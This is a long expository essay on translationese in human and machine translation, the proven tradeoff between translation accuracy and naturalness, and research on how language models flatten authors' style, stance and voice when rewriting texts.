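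Other classifiers count sequences of parts of speech. Software labels each word as a noun, verb, article and so on, then counts every run of two or three labels. These counts can distinguish the two phrases in Gellerstam's example, because *en fånig sak* is an article, an adjective and a noun, while *något fånigt* is a pronoun and an adjective. Volansky, in *On the Features of Translationese*, tested many such features separately. *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models* (Valentini, Wright and colleagues, 2026) lists the resulting accuracies as 96 percent for function words and 98 percent for runs of three parts of speech, but only 72 percent for variety of vocabulary and 65 percent for average sentence length. Researchers had derived the two weak measures from the simplification hypothesis, whereas the part-of-speech sequences mostly pick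 up interference.

### Universal features or a set of dialects

That ranking suggests that the source language matters more than Baker's list implies. Koppel and Ordan tested this by having their program identify which of the five languages a piece was translated from. It was correct 92.7 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing, and it mostly confused French, Italian and Spanish with one another. So speeches translated from German and from Finnish end up in recognizably different kinds of English, which Koppel and Ordan call dialects of translationese.

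They then trained the program to tell original English from translations out of one language and tested it on translations out of another. After training on Italian, it was right 91 percent of the time with French but only 56 percent with Finnish, barely better than chance. Some markers reverse depending on the source language. *Me* was much rarer in translations from Finnish than in original English, but more common in translations from German.

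Translations from different languages also shared some features, however. When the researchers kept only the twenty function words that best separated translations in general from originals, accuracy stayed above 80 percent even when they trained on translations from Finnish and tested on translations from another language. When they added newspaper articles translated from Greek, Hebrew and Korean to the speeches, they could still recognize translations from eight languages 90.5 percent of the time. *The* was again unusually frequent in the translated articles, as were most connectives. But of the thirteen pronouns that had been scarcer in the translated speeches, only *he* and *his* were clearly scarcer in the translated articles.

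The linguist Juliane House has argued that there are no universals of translation as such, because what looks like one varies with the languages and the type of text. The pronoun results support her view. The connective results are harder to reconcile with it, but every text in these experiments was in English, and people translating into other languages may not share this habit. If translators normalized, exaggerating the typical features of the new language, a text full of words peculiar to that language should look translated, but Tirkkonen-Condit's readers assumed that such words were a sign of an original text.

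There is a more practical objection to the classifiers. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Translationese-index*, point out that topic can mislead them, and that a translation may read quite naturally while an original reads badly. They therefore measure translationese by degree. They train one small language model on deliberately literal translations and another on idiomatic ones, then compare how probable each model makes a new translation $y$ of a source text $x$:

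$$T(y \mid x) = \log P_{\text{literal}}(y \mid x) - \log P_{\text{idiomatic}}(y \mid x)$$

A higher score means more translationese. Anything the two models share, such as knowledge of the subject, should roughly cancel out. The scores correlated moderately with expert annotators' ratings (about 0.42). They barely correlated with the standard automatic measures of translation quality, so tuning a system on those measures might not reduce its translationese.

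### What language models do

Large language models often translate too literally, even though their training on enormous amounts of text by native writers should teach them natural phrasing. For *Lost in Literalism*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked three expert translators to mark every stretch of unnaturally literal language, or translationese, in documents that several models had translated from English to Chinese or from German to English. The documents included news, encyclopedia entries and forum posts. The researchers counted a document's translationese as substantial if the marked stretches made up more than 20 percent of its length, averaged over the three translators. They found substantial translationese in 45.0 percent of the Chinese documents and 51.1 percent of the English ones.

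One model translated *cats suffer night blindness* with a Chinese verb that people use for suffering a blow or a loss, but not normally for having an illness. But the marked passages had stiff sentence structure more often than stiff phrases, by about two to one in Chinese and five to one in English.

Telling a model to write naturally did not reliably help, and in one comparison it raised GPT-4's share of bad documents from 50 to 53 percent. But having GPT-4 polish its own translation lowered the share from 43 to 25 percent. The model could evidently write more naturally, but did not when the task was to translate.

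Li and colleagues trace this to *supervised fine-tuning*, in which developers train a model on example tasks paired with reference answers. For translation, those answers usually come from the collections researchers use to test translation systems. The three translators examined 500 such examples and, by the same 20 percent standard, found substantial translationese in 40.4 percent of the Chinese answers and 34.2 percent of the English ones. A model trained on them may learn to translate by matching each piece of the source to a piece of the target.

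To fix this, the researchers had GPT-4 polish the answers in the training set and then trained two smaller models on the polished version. Expert translators ranked three systems from best to worst, and in Chinese they gave the model trained on polished answers an average rank of 1.4, against 2.3 for the model trained on the originals. One German sentence used the separable verb *aufwarten*, to offer. The model trained on the originals translated only half of the verb and wrote that some amplifiers "wait with an authenticity", while the model trained on polished answers had them *deliver a level of authenticity*. Automatic scores for overall quality also rose slightly. Training on translations that GPT-4 had made directly, without polishing, did not make the output more natural, so the gain did not come only from copying a stronger model. Deleting the least natural fifth of the training examples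 also helped.

This is good evidence that training examples cause some of the problem in the smaller models. The evidence is indirect for GPT-4, because OpenAI has not published what it trained on. The main figures also lack a human baseline, since the translators marked no human translations of the same documents. The training answers are a rough substitute, and the models were not dramatically worse than those answers. Li and colleagues also did not measure whether polishing removes oddities that the author intended, which are rare in an amplifier brochure but may be common in a novel or an angry note. Griebel and Underwood examined the relation between fluency and faithfulness in 106 novels.

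Kunz and colleagues tested the newer GPT-5 on 600 lines of English film and television dialogue that a student annotator had also translated into idiomatic Swedish. A second annotator judged GPT-5's version equally acceptable in about 40 percent of cases and better in another 6 percent. The first annotator had chosen lines that an older system translated badly, so the failures don't measure how often GPT-5 goes wrong in general, but they do show what is still difficult. GPT-5 translated *Why don't you go get some sleep?* almost word for word, which kept the content but changed the speaker's stance. The English line is a kind suggestion, but the Swedish sounds as if the speaker is asking for an explanation.

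The same study also examined interference inside smaller models by comparing the probabilities they gave to the stilted and idiomatic Swedish versions of each line. When the models saw only the Swedish, they gave the idiomatic line the higher probability in 46 to 58 percent of cases, depending on the model. When the prompt included the English sentence and asked for a translation, the range fell to 32 to 49 percent. Adding a few earlier lines of dialogue usually reversed some of this drop, but for most models not all of it.

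Valentini and colleagues tested whether AI writing resembles translation even without a source text. They gave Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 the opening sentence of a speech in the European Parliament and had them continue it directly in German, Spanish, Greek or English. A classifier trained only on human writing and human translations labelled 60.2 percent of Gemini's German texts and 37.6 percent of Llama's as translations. The rates were lower for Greek and for Pashto, which the researchers tested with encyclopedia articles. When they used a set of speeches whose originals were certainly produced by native speakers, the rate was still 18 to 26 percentage points higher for German than for English.

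The researchers consider two explanations. The models may work partly in English internally, or they may have learned German from web pages that were themselves translations. This experiment cannot distinguish between the two. The second explanation would account for why Greek and Pashto did better, since the web probably has less text translated into those languages.

In German, the models mostly avoided *äußerst* ("extremely"), a strong sign of translated text, but they used the very common word *auch* ("also") at a frequency closer to that of translations than of native German. A native speaker who checked a small sample flagged none of Gemini's German sentences. This doesn't conflict with the classifier's result, because the speaker saw single sentences and the classifier had some 2,000 words. Valentini and colleagues suspect that preference tuning, in which developers train a model towards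 answers that people rate highly, has removed the signs of translation that raters notice and left the others. If so, a German letter drafted by a chatbot may contain English habits that neither the sender nor the recipient can notice.

Some of this text then becomes training material for later models. Kunz (2026), in *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning*, trained small models on English that another model had translated from 24 languages. Equal-sized samples of the translations contained between about 351,000 and 611,000 different word forms, compared with 836,000 in original English. Every model trained on the translations was worse at predicting original English than a model trained on original English. Koppel and Ordan's dialects also survived, in that models whose training text came from similar languages were better at predicting one another's text.

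### The author's age and gender

Since a translation so reliably shows which language it came from, it may also show something of who wrote it. In *Personalized Machine Translation*, Rabinovich, Mirkin and colleagues (2016) looked for one crude trace of the author, gender, partly because they had translations labelled with it. A classifier that counts function words and part-of-speech sequences can tell speeches by men from speeches by women fairly well. The researchers reasoned that if a translation keeps the features that mark a speaker's gender, the classifier should do about as well on the translation as on the original.

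The texts were speeches from the European Parliament and TED talks. The machine translation was statistical, meaning it joined phrases from a large table of earlier translations. Neural systems have since replaced this method. The figures below are the percentages of texts for which the classifier correctly identified the speaker's gender. Guessing would give 50%.

| Texts | Original | Human translation | Ordinary machine translation | Best personalized system |
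|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament, French to English | 81.4 | 75.0 | 77.6 | 81.4 |
| Parliament, German to English | 76.1 | 68.2 | 69.6 | 76.6 |
| Parliament, English to French | 77.3 | 56.5 | 60.1 | 65.3 |
| Parliament, English to German | 77.1 | 59.7 | 63.9 | 69.5 |
| TED talks, English to French | 80.4 | 73.8 | 70.7 | 77.7 |

The signal of the author's gender weakened in every translation, and it nearly vanished in speeches translated from English. Human translators of the parliamentary speeches lost more of it than the machine did. Rabinovich and colleagues suggest that this was because editors had tidied those speeches before publication and the translators had left traces of their own gender. When the researchers plotted the English texts by their function words, translations and originals formed visibly separate clusters, while texts by men and women overlapped.

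The traces of gender that survived translation could also mislead. *Must* was more typical of men in the original English speeches, but more typical of women in speeches translated from French. The French women used *doit* and *doivent* more than the men did, and the translators correctly rendered these words as *must*. A reader who knows the English pattern would therefore misjudge the speaker's gender, even though the translation is accurate.

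The personalized systems in the last column had separate phrase tables and language models for male and female speakers. They restored much of the lost signal and lowered quality by at most about 0.3 points on BLEU, a 100-point score for overlap with a reference translation. In one speech, a Frenchman said that two words were not *vraiment* the same. The ordinary system translated this as *not really the same*, and the system for men translated it as *not exactly the same*, because *exactly* was more typical of men in the English data.

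This probably doesn't preserve anyone's voice. The Frenchman said *vraiment*, which *really* translates perfectly well, but the system used a word more typical of the men in its data. It would likewise make a woman who talks nothing like the average woman sound more like the average woman. The classifier can't detect this problem because it scores a text by how typical it is of a group. To make a translation sound like one person, a system would need examples of that person's writing and a test of whether the person was still recognizable in the translation. Still, the experiment showed that systems of the time were discarding information about the speaker that they could have kept.

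By 2020 neural systems had taken over, and in *You Sound Just Like Your Father*, Dirk Hovy, Federico Bianchi and Tommaso Fornaciari tested how these systems changed the apparent age and gender of writers. They ran customer reviews by people whose age and gender they knew through Google Translate, Bing and DeepL. Classifiers then guessed the writers' age and gender from the originals and from the translations. The translations made the writers seem older and more male than they were, whereas merely blurring the evidence would have caused errors in both directions. The researchers attribute this skew to the systems having learned from text in which older men were over-represented.

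To a classifier, then, a young woman's translated review could seem to be by an older man. The experiment did not test whether human readers would have the same impression, nor did it test current language models, which developers train on different data and in different ways.

### Emotion, and what post-editors put back

Age and gender are poor stand-ins for a voice, since the writer shares them with millions of people. Emotion comes closer because it is part of the writer's stance. Castaldo, Monti and Castilho (2026), in *Emotion Profiling in LLM-Based Literary Translation*, compared Italian versions of 121 passages from Margaret Atwood's novel *Oryx and Crake*. They used translations by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a Mistral model, *post-edited* versions in which professional literary translators had corrected each machine draft, and a published human translation.

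The researchers looked up the words of each version in an Italian emotion dictionary, which records how strongly a word is associated with each of eight basic emotions, such as fear, joy and trust. They then computed *density*, the share of content words that appear in the dictionary, and *intensity*, the average strength of the associations. A passage with a few violent words has low density and high intensity.

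The human translation had the highest density of emotion words. It contained 738, compared with 717 and 718 in the two GPT versions and 636 in Mistral's. Post-editing by translators raised the counts in all three machine versions to between 728 and 745 and brought their density closer to the human translation's. It also raised intensity sharply in GPT-4's draft and slightly in GPT-3.5's, but lowered it in Mistral's.

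The versions differed most where the human translation was most intense. Castaldo and colleagues identified these peaks and counted one as preserved if another version came within one standard deviation of the human translation. GPT-3.5 preserved five peaks, and GPT-4 and Mistral preserved six each. Post-editing raised the count to eight for GPT-3.5 and seven for GPT-4, but lowered it to four for Mistral. The paper reports twenty peaks, but its percentages fit only a total of thirteen. With either total, post-editors left many peaks unrestored.

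Castaldo and colleagues suggest that translators made many small changes to GPT-4's draft because it was fluent, but had to rethink whole sentences in GPT-3.5's weaker one. They also suggest that Mistral's draft had so many plain errors that the translators had no attention left for feeling. This is plausible, but it rests on differences of one to three sentences. The researchers also used a single human translation as their standard and did not measure Atwood's English, so a version that departs from the published Italian might in principle be closer to her.

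Their second experiment does compare translations with their sources. Two other systems translated a million words of Italian science fiction by amateur writers on Wattpad into English. Both produced more emotion words than the originals contained, and the one based on a language model favoured words for trust, surprise and anticipation more than the other did. The differences were modest but too consistent to be due to chance, and they were again largest in the most emotional passages. Part of the surplus could come from the Italian list of emotion words, which was adapted from an English one and may miss words that Italians use. The researchers still found shifts when they scored emotion in other ways, but not always in the same direction.

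The incomplete recovery after post-editing fits earlier work that did not involve emotion. In 2019, Antonio Toral found that post-edited translations were simpler, more standardized and closer to the source's grammar than translations made from scratch. He called the result *post-editese*. In 2022, Sheila Castilho and Natália Resende found that post-edited literary texts resembled the machine's output more than they resembled human translation. A translator editing a draft has to notice when a sentence is not angry enough, even though it may contain no error, whereas translating from scratch requires deciding how angry it should be. A writer correcting a chatbot's draft in her own language has much the same difficulty.

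## Why a translation cannot be both fully accurate and fully natural

Translators from Schleiermacher to Venuti have treated faithfulness and fluency as conflicting goals, mostly from experience. *You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score* (Flamich, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) defines both exactly for translation systems and proves that, past a certain point, a system can improve one only by losing some of the other.

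*Accuracy* is how much of the source's meaning the output keeps. Flamich and colleagues start from a *distortion* Δ, a number that is lowest when a translation matches the meaning of the source, or of a professional's reference translation, and that grows as the meanings diverge. A system's accuracy is its average distortion with the sign reversed:

$$\text{accuracy}(Q) = -\,\mathbb{E}\,[\Delta(x, r, y)]$$

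Here $Q$ is the system, $x$ is a source text, $r$ is the reference translation and $y$ is the system's output. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all source texts and all outputs the system might produce for them.

*Naturalness* ignores the source. Imagine collecting everything the system produces and throwing away the texts it was translating. How often each possible text turns up in this pile is the system's output distribution, $Q_y$. How often each text turns up in ordinary writing in the target language is the *reference distribution*, $R_y$. Naturalness is the distance $D$ between the two, again with the sign reversed:

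$$\text{naturalness}(Q) = -D(Q_y, R_y)$$

The distance is zero only when the distributions are identical, in which case no critic can tell the system's output from ordinary writing. A program that ignored its input and printed random sentences from German newspapers would produce perfectly natural text, but it would not translate the input.

The function $A(N)$ is the best accuracy that any system can reach while keeping its naturalness at $N$ or above:

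$$A(N) = \max_{Q}\ \text{accuracy}(Q) \quad \text{subject to} \quad -D(Q_y, R_y) \ge N$$

Flamich and colleagues prove that $A(N)$ never increases as $N$ rises. A stricter demand for naturalness leaves fewer systems to choose from, and the best of a smaller group can't be more accurate than the best of the larger group that contains it. They also prove that $A(N)$ is concave, meaning that it bulges upwards, if $D$ is convex in its first argument. Convexity here means that a blend of two systems' outputs is no further from ordinary writing than the average of the two systems' distances. For example, someone could take two of the best systems and toss a coin to decide which one translates each text. The accuracy of this mixture is the average of the two systems' accuracies, and its naturalness is at least the average of theirs, so the curve can't fall below the straight line between the two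 systems' points.

The theorem alone doesn't establish a conflict, because a flat line never increases either. The most accurate system is perfectly natural only if its output distribution is exactly $R_y$. Defining $R_y$ to match that distribution would make natural English one thing in translations from German and another in translations from Japanese, which Flamich and colleagues reject as absurd. If $R_y$ is instead fixed without regard to the source language, an exact match would be a remarkable coincidence.

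The conflict between accuracy and naturalness is weaker when Δ, the measure of accuracy, is coarse. If Δ gives a hundred paraphrases the same score, a system can choose the one that reads most like ordinary writing without losing accuracy. The conflict matters when one language regularly expresses something that the other regularly leaves out, and Δ penalizes the loss. Flamich and colleagues expect it to be mild between Spanish and Catalan and severe between German and Japanese.

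### The teacher's gender

In the German sentence *Meine Lehrerin ist nett*, the ending *-in* shows that the teacher is a woman. The English translation "My teacher is nice" loses this, and "My female teacher is nice" keeps it but sounds unnatural.

Some invented numbers show the size of the problem. Suppose that half the German sentences have a female teacher and half a male one, and that English writers mark a teacher's gender 2 percent of the time, evenly split. Ordinary English then has 1 percent *female teacher*, 1 percent *male teacher* and 98 percent plain *teacher*. A system marks the gender, correctly, in a share $m$ of its translations, where $m$ is at least 0.02. It therefore keeps that share of the information. For the distance, take *total variation*, which is half the sum of the differences in frequency:

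$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\big|\tfrac{m}{2}-0.01\big| + \big|\tfrac{m}{2}-0.01\big| + \big|(1-m)-0.98\big|\Big) = m - 0.02$$

Total variation $D$ also gives the success rate of the best possible critic, who sees one sentence and guesses whether it came from the system or from ordinary English. If both sources are equally likely, the critic is right with probability $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + D)$.

| Gender marked, and so kept | Distance from ordinary English | Best critic is right |
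|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 | 50% |
| 10% | 0.08 | 54% |
| 50% | 0.48 | 74% |
| 100% | 0.98 | 99% |

If each lost gender counts as a distortion of 1, then $A(N) = -0.98 - N$, a straight line. No system can do better, because a system at distance $D$ from ordinary English can mark gender at most $D$ more often than English writers do. With other distances the line bends. Under the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure from information theory, naturalness falls faster as the system marks gender more often. Going from 2 to 12 percent marked lowers naturalness by about 0.12, while going from 90 to 100 percent lowers it by about 0.71.

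Forms of politeness work the same way. German speakers choose between *du* and *Sie*, which both become *you* in English. English could preserve the difference by adding *mate* or *sir*. If half the German sentences use each form, and English speakers add such a word 4 percent of the time, split evenly between the two, the distance is $m - 0.04$. A system that kept every distinction would add *mate* or *sir* to every sentence, at a distance of 0.96. Japanese is harder because its verb forms express respect and social distance. Flamich and colleagues point out that a completely accurate English version would have to keep paraphrasing the speakers' relationship.

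In the other direction, the translator has to add something. *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* (Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal, 2026) argues that accuracy includes leaving open what the source leaves open, as long as the target language allows it. Often it doesn't. To translate the tenant's note into Polish, the translator must decide whether the tenant addresses Mr Hale familiarly or formally, a choice the tenant never made. A first-person verb in the past tense would also reveal whether the tenant is a man or a woman. The paper argues that several translations can then be equally compatible with the source. Those translations may still give the tenant quite different attitudes to the landlord.

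### One sentence or many

"My female teacher is nice" is a normal English sentence, which people write when they are comparing two teachers. Only its frequency in a system's output reveals the translation, just as translationese classifiers rely on the frequency of function words. Flamich and colleagues define naturalness for a system's whole output, not for individual sentences, so the theorem allows any single translation to be both accurate and natural. For example, "The boiler has been off since Tuesday" can be translated into German without loss. Even "My teacher is nice" may lose nothing if the next sentence begins with *She*, which conveys the teacher's gender.

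A single politeness error can be just as hard to notice, because a reader could take one non-honorific form for the writer's choice. *Women, Infamous, and Exotic Beings* (2025) compares how often language models and Wikipedia use honorifics. When GPT-4o translated into Hindi and was given people's names, it used honorifics 56.1 percent of the time, while Hindi Wikipedia used them 86.6 percent of the time.

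Single sentences also show a tension between accuracy and fluency, though a looser one. Lim, Vylomova and colleagues (2024), in *Simpson's Paradox and the Accuracy-Fluency Tradeoff in Translation*, compared different translations of the same sentence, which raters had scored out of 25 for accuracy and for fluency. One German version of *I issued you a refund of the book* used the ordinary verb for "gave" and scored 25 for fluency and 23 for accuracy. Another used the exact verb in a tense that belongs to formal writing, and scored 23 for fluency and 25 for accuracy. Most sentences followed this pattern. But when Lim and colleagues pooled all the machine translations, accuracy and fluency rose together, presumably because easy sentences do well on both and hard ones badly. Even within single sentences the pattern is only a tendency, since at least 14 percent of the machine translations must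 have had full marks for both (58.4 percent had them for accuracy and 55.6 percent for fluency).

### Choosing what counts as natural

Flamich and colleagues leave the choice of $R_y$ to whoever builds or tests the system. They recommend text originally written in the target language over translations, and text from the relevant field where terminology matters. They also suggest that a developer might filter out curse words, in which case a perfectly natural system would never write *bugger all*, even if the speaker had said it.

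Suppose the tenant's neighbours write *nowt* in 40 percent of the messages where they mean *nothing*, and edited prose never uses it. On this word choice, a system that always writes *nothing* is at distance 0 from edited prose and 0.4 from the neighbours' writing. Both distances measure naturalness, but the system can only reduce the second by sometimes writing *nowt*, which increases the first.

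In rewriting within one language, whether accuracy and naturalness conflict depends on the reference used to judge what is natural. If the reference is the users' own writing, a program that returned every message unchanged would be both perfectly accurate and perfectly natural. The conflict appears only when somebody picks a different reference, such as business letters. The tenant who asked for something more professional roughly did this, but a person who asks for a grammar check may not have meant to.

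Translation cannot avoid the conflict this way. Nobody in Poland writes like a tenant from Barnsley, so text by "people like this speaker" would have to come from people someone judged comparable, and Schleiermacher's doubts about a German Tacitus apply to them too. Even with a well-chosen group, a system could give one tenant's swearing to another and still count as perfectly natural, because its output as a whole would be the same. Keeping each person's manner with that person is a matter of accuracy, and it requires a Δ that counts manner.

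In commercial systems, developers make these decisions for everyone. *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (Google Translate Research Team, 2026) describes training a family of open translation models by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards outputs that earn a high reward. The reward combined several accuracy scores with a "Naturalness Autorater", a language model instructed to penalize any stretch of text that did not sound like a native speaker, unless the oddity came from an odd source. That exception should help a writer with unusual phrasing. But adding the scores together sets the same trade-off between accuracy and naturalness for every text, including contracts and love letters. And because the autorater relies on a language model's idea of a native speaker, it might well miss the subtler signs of translation that Valentini and colleagues found in models' own writing.

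### Tests on competing systems

Nobody can compute $A(N)$ for real languages, because that would require searching through every possible system. Flamich and colleagues approximated it for English to German, using texts from the 2024 competition at WMT, the yearly machine translation conference. They had Gemini 1.5 Flash write 1,024 translations of each text. They scored accuracy with chrF, which counts strings of letters shared with a professional's translation, and with Comet, a neural network trained to predict human ratings. To score naturalness, they measured how predictable each translation was to a small language model, using 20,000 German news items as the reference. They then chose how much weight to give accuracy relative to naturalness, picked the translation of each text with the best combined score, and averaged the results. They repeated this for many weightings.

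The averages fell on a downward-sloping, concave curve, as the theorem predicts. This supports the theorem less than it seems to, because picking the candidates with the best weighted total at each relative weight of accuracy and naturalness produces a curve of that shape from any set of scores, unless the same candidates always score best on both. The curve also overstates what a single system could achieve, as Flamich and colleagues acknowledge, because choosing the best version of each text separately is easier than building one system that does well on all of them.

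The accuracy and naturalness scores are both flawed. Gain and colleagues took good translations and replaced either the source or the reference translation with an unrelated one. Replacing the reference lowered the Comet score, on average, more than ten times as much as replacing the source. Comet's accuracy score therefore largely measures how close a translation is to one translator's version. The German news was always more predictable than the systems' output, so in practice the more predictable translation counted as more natural. This standard penalizes an unexpected phrase even if a German author wrote it.

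Human ratings of the competing systems are better evidence. Professional translators had marked errors in the English to German, English to Spanish and Japanese to Chinese submissions, and Flamich and colleagues sorted these into accuracy errors and fluency errors. Accuracy and fluency improved together among the weaker systems, but among the strongest, the more accurate systems tended to be less fluent, most clearly in German and Chinese. A system from Unbabel, which its developers had evidently tuned to the automatic metric Comet, led the automatic rankings and was very accurate, but its fluency suffered and human judges preferred other systems.

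In *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?*, Shayegh, Peter and colleagues (2025) compared pairs of translation systems using five sets of WMT ratings from 2023 and 2024. In 26 to 33 percent of pairs, one system was more accurate and the other more fluent. In the rest, one system was better at both. Most developers can still improve accuracy and fluency together, and the limit matters mainly to those whose systems are already near it.

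For a speaker's voice, how Flamich and colleagues classify errors matters more than the tradeoff curve. They count mistakes of register as fluency errors, so making a blunt witness sound formal would not change the accuracy score, even though a court interpreter who did this would break the profession's codes.

### A test on novels

Fiction should be hard to translate well, because the novelist's phrasing is much of what a translation should preserve. Griebel and Underwood examined 130,486 translated paragraphs from 106 novels in 16 languages. The translations were by humans, Google Translate and the smallest TranslateGemma model.

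To measure fluency, they replaced every word with its part of speech and trained a classifier to tell translated paragraphs from paragraphs of 115 novels written in English between 1800 and 1930. The classifier was right 76 percent of the time on books outside its training data. A paragraph's fluency score was the classifier's estimated probability that it was not a translation. To measure faithfulness, they used CometKiwi, a relative of Comet that predicts quality from the source and the translation, without a reference translation.

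Across all paragraphs, the rank correlation between fluency and faithfulness was only −0.037, on a scale from −1 to 1. But longer paragraphs scored lower on both measures, which partly hid any conflict. After controlling for length, Griebel and Underwood found these correlations:

| Translations | Correlation of fluency with faithfulness |
|---|---|
| All | −0.083 |
| Human | −0.078 |
| Google Translate | −0.051 |
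| TranslateGemma | +0.013 |

These correlations are small. A correlation of −0.083 means that differences in one ranking account for less than 1 percent of the differences in the other. The strongest correlation, in paragraphs of 61 to 100 words, was only −0.125.

TranslateGemma's result doesn't show that it avoided the tradeoff between accuracy and naturalness. A small model may be far enough from the limit to improve at both, and its training rewarded both. Its faithfulness scores also clustered near the top, leaving little variation that could correlate with naturalness. The choice of reference text may also have affected the naturalness scores. The classifier judged only 15 percent of TranslateGemma's paragraphs more likely original than translated, compared with 28 percent of the human ones, but its standard was English from 1800 to 1930. Modern prose would look unnatural by that standard,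 even if it reads well today.

The faithfulness score is the weaker part of the study. Griebel and Underwood suspect that CometKiwi scores translations higher partly for copying the source's structure. If so, some of the negative correlation only means that literal translations look translated. They checked the score by translating TranslateGemma's output back into the original language and comparing meanings, and the two measures agreed well. But literal translations also keep their meaning well when translated back, so the check can't rule out this bias.

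Controlling for length was certainly necessary. In *Penalizing Length*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) joined error-free translated passages end to end, and CometKiwi's score fell by 1.5 to 5.6 points out of 100 as the text grew from one passage to five. They also cite evidence that scores trained mainly on machine output undervalue human translations, which are more varied. That is a problem for a comparison of novelists' translators with machines, and it could make a translator's bold solution look unfaithful. The fluency measure would not reward bold vocabulary either. It reduces every word to its part of speech, so a translator who found a dialect equivalent for *nowt* would score the same as one who used the standard word for *nothing*.

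## What AI rewriting changes in style, stance and argument

Rewriting gives a better view than translation of what language models change when the task doesn't force them to, because a model improving an English text in English could keep nearly all the words that a machine translator would have to replace.

### Three models, one direction

Van Nuenen took 300 personal stories, averaging 244 words, from Reddit posts, written recollections, Facebook confessions and transcribed oral histories. In March 2026 he gave each story to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with three separate instructions: to improve it while preserving its meaning, to improve it while preserving the author's voice and emotional tone, and just to rewrite it.

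Under the first instruction, all thirteen of his markers moved in the same direction in all three models. These are the averages for eight of them:

| Marker | Change | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Contractions | −31% | −0.48 |
| First-person pronouns | −9% | −0.57 |
| Emotion words | +14% | +0.58 |
| Function words | −8% | −1.13 |
| Word length | +9% | +1.50 |
| Variety of vocabulary | +53% | +1.59 |
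| Commas | +67% | +1.40 |
| Dashes | +326% | +1.12 |

The first three effect sizes are paired and the others are pooled, so the two groups can't be compared directly. The figure for dashes looks large partly because the originals had so few, but the share of stories with at least one dash rose from 26 to 72 percent.

The size of the effect differed a lot between models. The mean absolute *d* across the thirteen markers was 0.60 for GPT-5.4, 1.29 for Claude and 1.45 for Gemini. The wording of the request mattered much less. The average over the three models was 1.11 with *improve* and 1.16 with *rewrite*, so the models polish a story even when the request doesn't ask them to improve it.

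Contractions fell most in the stories closest to speech. The drop was large in the oral histories (*d* = −1.15), smaller in the Reddit posts (−0.53) and slight in the written recollections (−0.11), where GPT-5.4 added some. Van Nuenen concludes that the models pull both formal and informal stories towards one register, rather than simply removing informality. A note like the tenant's, which is practically speech, is far from that register.

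Some of these changes are ordinary editing, since anyone who tidies a transcript will add commas and take out a few *gonna*s. Van Nuenen did not have human editors improve the same stories, so his figures don't show which changes are specific to AI and which any editor would make.

### Asking for the author's voice

When van Nuenen told the models to preserve the author's voice and emotional tone, the average effect fell by about a third, from 1.11 to 0.76. This is still close to the conventional threshold for a large effect.

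The instruction worked much better on some markers than on others. It roughly halved the changes in emotion words and word length, and contractions stopped falling on average because GPT-5.4 and Claude now added a few. But it reduced the loss of first-person pronouns and function words by only 10 to 15 percent, and variety of vocabulary still rose by 35 percent. Van Nuenen suggests that users have more control over what a model adds than over what it removes. Contractions don't fit this well, since the models normally remove them but the instruction still had a strong effect. Perhaps the instruction works best on features that people associate with a personal voice, such as contractions, and less well on those they rarely notice, such as how often a writer uses *of*.

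A model told to preserve a writer's voice can also perform a voice instead. In one story, the writer sees that a stranger on a chat server has changed their name to "disgusting trash", messages them to ask if they are all right, and afterwards feels "nothing but the purest form of happiness". Claude, told to preserve the voice, changed this to "Not proud, not accomplished—just genuinely, quietly happy." It also added a moment when something shifted inside the narrator. The rewrite replaces the writer's eagerness to share good news with the tone of a memoir. Van Nuenen picked his examples for their strong effects, so most rewrites will change the voice less.

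Claude's rewrites also became more like one another when it was asked to preserve the voice. Van Nuenen compared how widely the stories varied on 58 features before and after rewriting. Claude narrowed the variation on 78 percent of the features when asked simply to improve the stories, and on 95 percent when asked to preserve the voice. GPT-5.4 and Gemini showed no such jump. Claude changed each story less under the voice-preserving instruction but made the stories more alike, which can happen if the smaller changes all lead towards the same idea of what a personal voice sounds like.

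### Richer texts that are more alike

Rewriting can make the vocabulary of a typical story 53 percent more varied and still homogenize language, because variety is measured within a single text, while homogenization concerns how much texts differ from each other. Suppose three writers use 50, 60 and 75 different words in every hundred, and a model raises these counts to 76, 78 and 80. Every text now has a more varied vocabulary, but the gap between the lowest and highest counts has shrunk from 25 words to 4. The writer who repeated words, whether for emphasis or from habit, has lost that trait.

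A rewrite can use more varied words and still be more predictable. Van Nuenen used GPT-2, a small and old language model, to measure the stories' *perplexity*, which is low when the model gives a high probability to each next word. The originals averaged 22.8, and the rewrites averaged 17.7 for GPT-5.4, 20.7 for Claude and 21.8 for Gemini. For example, replacing the third *sad* in a paragraph with *heartbroken* makes the vocabulary more varied, but it is the synonym most people would expect. But correcting misspellings also lowers perplexity, so not all of the drop is a loss of individuality.

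Van Nuenen tested whether each rewrite still resembled its source by comparing it with all 300 originals on word length and patterns of letters. The closest match was the true source for 14.3 percent of GPT-5.4's rewrites, 1.7 percent of Claude's and 1.0 percent of Gemini's, compared with 0.3 percent expected by chance. A second test based on words gave similar results.

These numbers overstate the loss somewhat. If a model lengthened everyone's words by the same amount, the differences between writers would survive, but a rewrite would often be closer to another writer's original than to its own. The comparison of variation on 58 features avoids this flaw and shows a smaller loss. Claude reduced variation on 78 percent of the features and Gemini on 74 percent, but GPT-5.4 on only 60 percent. GPT-5.4 also produced the most predictable text of the three while keeping the most trace of the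 source, so predictable prose isn't necessarily anonymous.

Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, looked for the same narrowing on a larger scale. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the final version in August 2026. The models rewrote only thousands of the more than 880,000 texts mentioned in Nature Asia's press release, *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Most of the rest were Reddit stories, local news articles and research abstracts that the researchers used to compare writing before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022.

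They calculated how much five measures of complexity in vocabulary and sentence structure varied among each month's texts, then averaged the five results. Variation declined in all three collections after the launch, though in research abstracts it was already declining and only began to fall faster. They then tested whether the estimated share of AI-written text in one month predicted the variation in later months, trying every delay from 1 to 20 months. The result was significant for abstracts at delays of five to eight months, for Reddit only at fourteen months, and for news at no delay. One significant result in twenty is about what chance would produce, so the Reddit finding is weak.

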